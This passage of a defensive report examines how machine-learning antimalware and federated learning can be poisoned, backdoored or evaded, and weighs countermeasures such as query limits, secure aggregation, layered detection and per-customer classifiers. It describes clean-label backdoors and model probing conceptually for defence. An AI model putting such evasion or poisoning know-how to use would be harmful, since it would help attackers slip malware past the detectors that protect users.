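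That is about eight times as much work for the first success. But when the researchers used a successful file as the starting point for the next batch, the success rate rose again to 1.5%. Hiding the score therefore only delays the attacker.

Trend Micro also recommends recording every query in the cloud. If an account seems to be probing the model, the vendor can close the account or return false results. Hundreds of variants of one file from one account should stand out, but an attacker can spread them over many accounts, so query limits work only if accounts are hard to get. False results are also risky because a programmer who scans hundreds of new builds might look like an attacker, and a false "harmless" verdict could leave the programmer unprotected.

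None of this protects the parts of the product that run on the endpoint, where an attacker can test files offline. Raff and colleagues suggest retraining often, so that an attack prepared for the old model may fail on the new one. But when Yang, Wang and colleagues tested antivirus products, ordinary updates did little to stop the altered malware.

### Several layers, and people who check them

A poisoned model does less harm if other detectors don't depend on it. A fixed rule against Word starting the command prompt still works even after a poisoner has made that launch look common. Similarly, a monotonic network could resist added content that fools an ordinary classifier. Raff and colleagues cite a Proofpoint spam filter that researchers evaded by building a copy of its model. Proofpoint said other parts of its detection system were unaffected.

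Extra detection layers can cause more false alarms. If two detectors each wrongly flag one harmless file in 100,000 and either can block a file, the combined rate can reach two in 100,000. Requiring both to agree would avoid this, but malware would then need to evade only one.

Human review can also miss attacks. Raff and colleagues recommend that experts check a random sample of verdicts, which lets the vendor estimate how common attacks are. But if one verdict in 10,000 involves an attack, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one. Analysts therefore have to spend much of their time on cases a detector has already flagged, and a successful backdoor stops the detector from flagging a case.

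### Privacy against inspection

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, so filters such as EE-detection cannot inspect them. In one common method, clients add random numbers, called masks, to their updates, and the masks cancel out in the total.

Suppose clients A, B and C have equally weighted updates of +0.10, +0.15 and −2.40. Their masks are +7, −3 and −4, which sum to zero. The server receives 7.10, −2.85 and −6.40. The sum is −2.15, the same as without masks, but the server can't identify C's update as the extreme one.

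Newer schemes let the server enforce some rules without reading the updates. Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, combine secure aggregation with a mathematical proof from each client that its update is within a size limit:

1. Each client encrypts its update with a new key and attaches the proof.
2. It splits the key among a committee of other clients, so that no single member can decrypt the update.
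3. The server discards clients whose proofs fail and adds up the remaining encrypted updates.
4. The committee members add up their pieces of the keys, which lets the server decrypt the sum and nothing else.

With a limit of 0.20, client C could send no value below −0.20. Ma and colleagues prove that malicious clients can affect the result only by sending false values within the allowed range. They assume that the server follows the protocol, though it may try to learn clients' data, and their main settings allow up to 5% malicious clients. In simulations with 1,000 clients, one aggregation took 37 to 55 seconds, compared with at least 203 to 341 seconds for the closest earlier scheme.

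These tests covered models with up to about 16,000 parameters, while F-Secure's 247 clients reported 41,975 different pairs. A size limit would also protect such a table poorly, because a limit high enough for the busiest honest machine would allow far more than 410 false launches. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated attacks can evade size limits, but consider them a low-overhead first defence against crude attacks.

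*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) runs robust aggregation on encrypted updates. Two or more servers share the work, and the scheme is designed to protect clients' privacy as long as at least one server is honest. Multiplying all the clients' encrypted updates by the same secret number hides the true values but keeps their order, so the servers can still find the largest and smallest values to drop when computing a trimmed mean.

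In a test on small colour photographs, accuracy was about 90% without an attack and fell only slightly when 40% of clients were malicious. The servers' communication depends on the rule for combining updates. With 200 clients and 100,000 parameters, it came to 0.5 gigabytes for FLTrust, which compares each update with one that the server trains on trusted data, 5.9 gigabytes for the trimmed mean and 26 gigabytes for Krum. Encryption also doesn't fix a rule's weaknesses, so a trimmed mean would still fail on a launch reported by more attackers than honest clients.

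*SRFed* (2026) addresses another weakness of robust aggregation, which works less well when honest clients have different data. It compares encrypted updates one neural network layer at a time and groups similar clients before filtering.

*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) has clients test the combined model on their own data and report its error, so the server doesn't inspect their updates. The server uses these reports to adjust the reputations of clients that took part in the previous round, and it favors clients with higher reputations. This works with ordinary secure aggregation, but a backdoor hardly changes the error on normal data, so the clients that planted it could keep their good reputations.

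### A leak in an encrypted filter

Combining privacy with filtering can fail in ways that are easy to miss. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) found a serious flaw in ShieldFL, a 2022 scheme that uses two servers to measure how similar each client's update is to the previous global update. The first server adds random noise to both, and the second decrypts the noisy versions and compares them.

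The flaw is that the client's update and the global update receive the same noise. Suppose one entry is 0.10 in the client's update and 0.04 in the global update, and the noise is 7.31. The second server decrypts 7.41 and 7.35, and subtracting them gives the true difference, 0.06. It can do this for every entry and every client. If it learns any one update, for example from a malicious client, it can calculate all the others.

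Wu and colleagues' replacement multiplies the encrypted updates first and adds noise only to the result, so the second server never decrypts a noisy copy of an update. The replacement still needs a trusted centre to hand out keys and two servers that don't collude. A malicious server could falsify the result. The researchers don't address backdoors that adapt to the defence, leaving them for future work.

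PRoVeFL may have a related weakness. To compute the trimmed mean, its servers decrypt the differences between clients' updates, multiplied by a number r. A server working with two malicious clients would know both their updates, so it could apparently calculate r and then recover other clients' values.

The requirement for separate servers is awkward for an antimalware vendor. Ma and colleagues point out that an organisation rarely isolates its own servers from one another, and that using outside ones adds cost and risk. The privacy gain also depends on what else the product uploads. If it already sends whole files or command lines to the vendor, hiding a table of launch counts adds little privacy, and being able to inspect that table may be more useful.

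### A different classifier for every customer

Most products give every customer the same model, so an attacker can buy one copy and test versions of malware on it until one gets through. At the Black Hat security conference in 2015, Klein and Peters proposed giving each customer a different classifier in *Defeating Machine Learning*. Other customers' classifiers might then catch malware that gets past the attacker's copy.

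Klein and Peters considered three ways to make the classifiers differ. Training each classifier on a random selection of the vendor's files adds no new information. Training a classifier on its own verdicts about the customer's files only reinforces what it has already learned. They preferred the third way, in which an analyst corrects the classifier's verdicts on local files and the classifier trains on the corrected examples.

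The experiment's base classifier was trained on 20,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious files. Ten variants were each trained on the same files plus 1,000 harmless local files. The local test files were apparently all files that the base classifier had wrongly flagged, and the variants wrongly flagged only 6.7% of them on average. On the vendor's test files, the variants performed about as well as the base classifier, with 2.3% false positives and 3.2% of malware missed.

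Any two variants shared about 46% of their errors. This is good evidence that local training changes a classifier, but the variants still have much in common, since two classifiers that each made errors on 3% of files independently would share very few. The 46% also combines false alarms with missed malware, and it comes from ordinary files. Malware that an attacker has deliberately altered may transfer better, as the changes in Kaspersky's test did. An attacker could also buy several copies and keep only malware that passes all of them.

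Klein and Peters named logistics, cost and perceived risk as reasons vendors had not adopted the idea. The ten variants illustrate the risk, because their false positive rates on the vendor's files ranged from 1.6% to 3.5%. A vendor that allows one false alarm in 100,000 would have to test every customer's classifier separately.

The proposal does not discuss poisoning, but local training makes it possible. Someone who can place files on a company's machines could plant a clean-label backdoor using files that an analyst would correctly confirm are harmless. Thirty such files would be 3% of the 1,000 local ones. In experiments by Tian and colleagues, 30 files among 300,000 harmless ones were enough to plant a backdoor, though in a different model.

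Damage from an attack on one customer's local classifier would stay with that customer as long as the classifier sends nothing back, but federated learning would spread it to every client. A vendor worried mainly about mass-produced malware could reasonably prefer separate classifiers. For a company that expects a targeted intrusion, training on random selections of the vendor's own files would be safer, even if the classifiers differ less.

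### Is an attack likely enough to justify the cost?

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies shouldn't pay for robust models, meaning models that are hard to fool. Training one can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation, and robust models are usually less accurate on ordinary data. Their argument compares the expected cost of errors:

ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

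Here A is the ordinary model's accuracy, z is the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. The formula assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. Leaving out the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

z = cₐpA / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp)

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this becomes z = pA. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model is worthwhile only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss rises to about 48 points.

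Raff and colleagues rate evasion as realistic when the attacker has limited knowledge of the model, and poisoning as unrealistic or impractical in every case. These ratings are their own judgement of a typical company, supported by a review of eight cases. They make exceptions for high-reward targets, government suppliers, and companies whose models other organisations rely on.

An antimalware vendor fits these exceptions well. Ransomware gangs make money by getting past its product, and anyone can buy a copy to study. Raff and colleagues conclude that robust machine learning was one of the few workable remedies for the attack on Cylance. Their general advice against robust models therefore doesn't apply to evasion of endpoint antimalware.

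Criminals with a financial motive may still not attack the model. Raff and colleagues point out that packing tools, which disguise a program's contents, are an easier way past antivirus products. They expect attacks on models to become the easiest route only as companies close the others.

The formula also treats all errors on ordinary files alike, which suits antimalware poorly because a robust model can pass the formula's test and still be unusable. A loss of 0.95 points that fell entirely on harmless files would cause about 9,500 extra false alarms per million, compared with the ten that Kaspersky's threshold allowed.

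Whether poisoning deserves its low rating depends on how the vendor trains its model. The rating is reasonable if an attacker must upload millions of files, and Raff and colleagues found no real case of poisoning by an attacker with limited knowledge. But it doesn't fit a shared table that one machine can change with 410 launches. Two of the remedies they suggest, signing data and controlling who labels it, also offer little protection when the attacker's own machine produces the data.

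### Matching choices to attack routes

Only two of the choices below help against all three routes: verifying clients and adding independent layers.

| Choice | Poisoned local models | Poisoned files uploaded for training | Evasion | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and range checks | Block impossible values | Little effect | Little effect | Plausible false data pass |
| Hardware attestation | Blocks edited tables and updates | No effect | Blocks false features, but not altered malware | Staged events pass; some machines can't take part |
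| Verified or paid clients | Limit the number of attackers | Limit mass uploads through the product | Limit accounts used for probing | Less anonymity; hijacked machines pass |
| Checks before a model's release | Catch large shifts and changes to listed launches | Catch errors on known test files | No effect | Delays; unknown triggers pass |
| Separate models for servers | Confine the damage to one group | Little effect if the models share training files | Malware may fail on another group | Small groups are easier to poison |
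| Hidden scores and query limits | No effect | No effect | Slow the search | Parts on the endpoint remain open to testing |
| Independent layers and human review | May stop the later intrusion | May stop the marked malware | May stop altered malware | False alarms and analysts' time |
| Secure aggregation with size limits | Blocks oversized updates | No effect | No effect | The server can't inspect individual updates |
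| A different classifier for each customer | Confines the damage to one customer, if nothing is sent back | Little effect on poison in shared files | Malware tested on one copy may fail on another | Separate testing; local files can carry poison |
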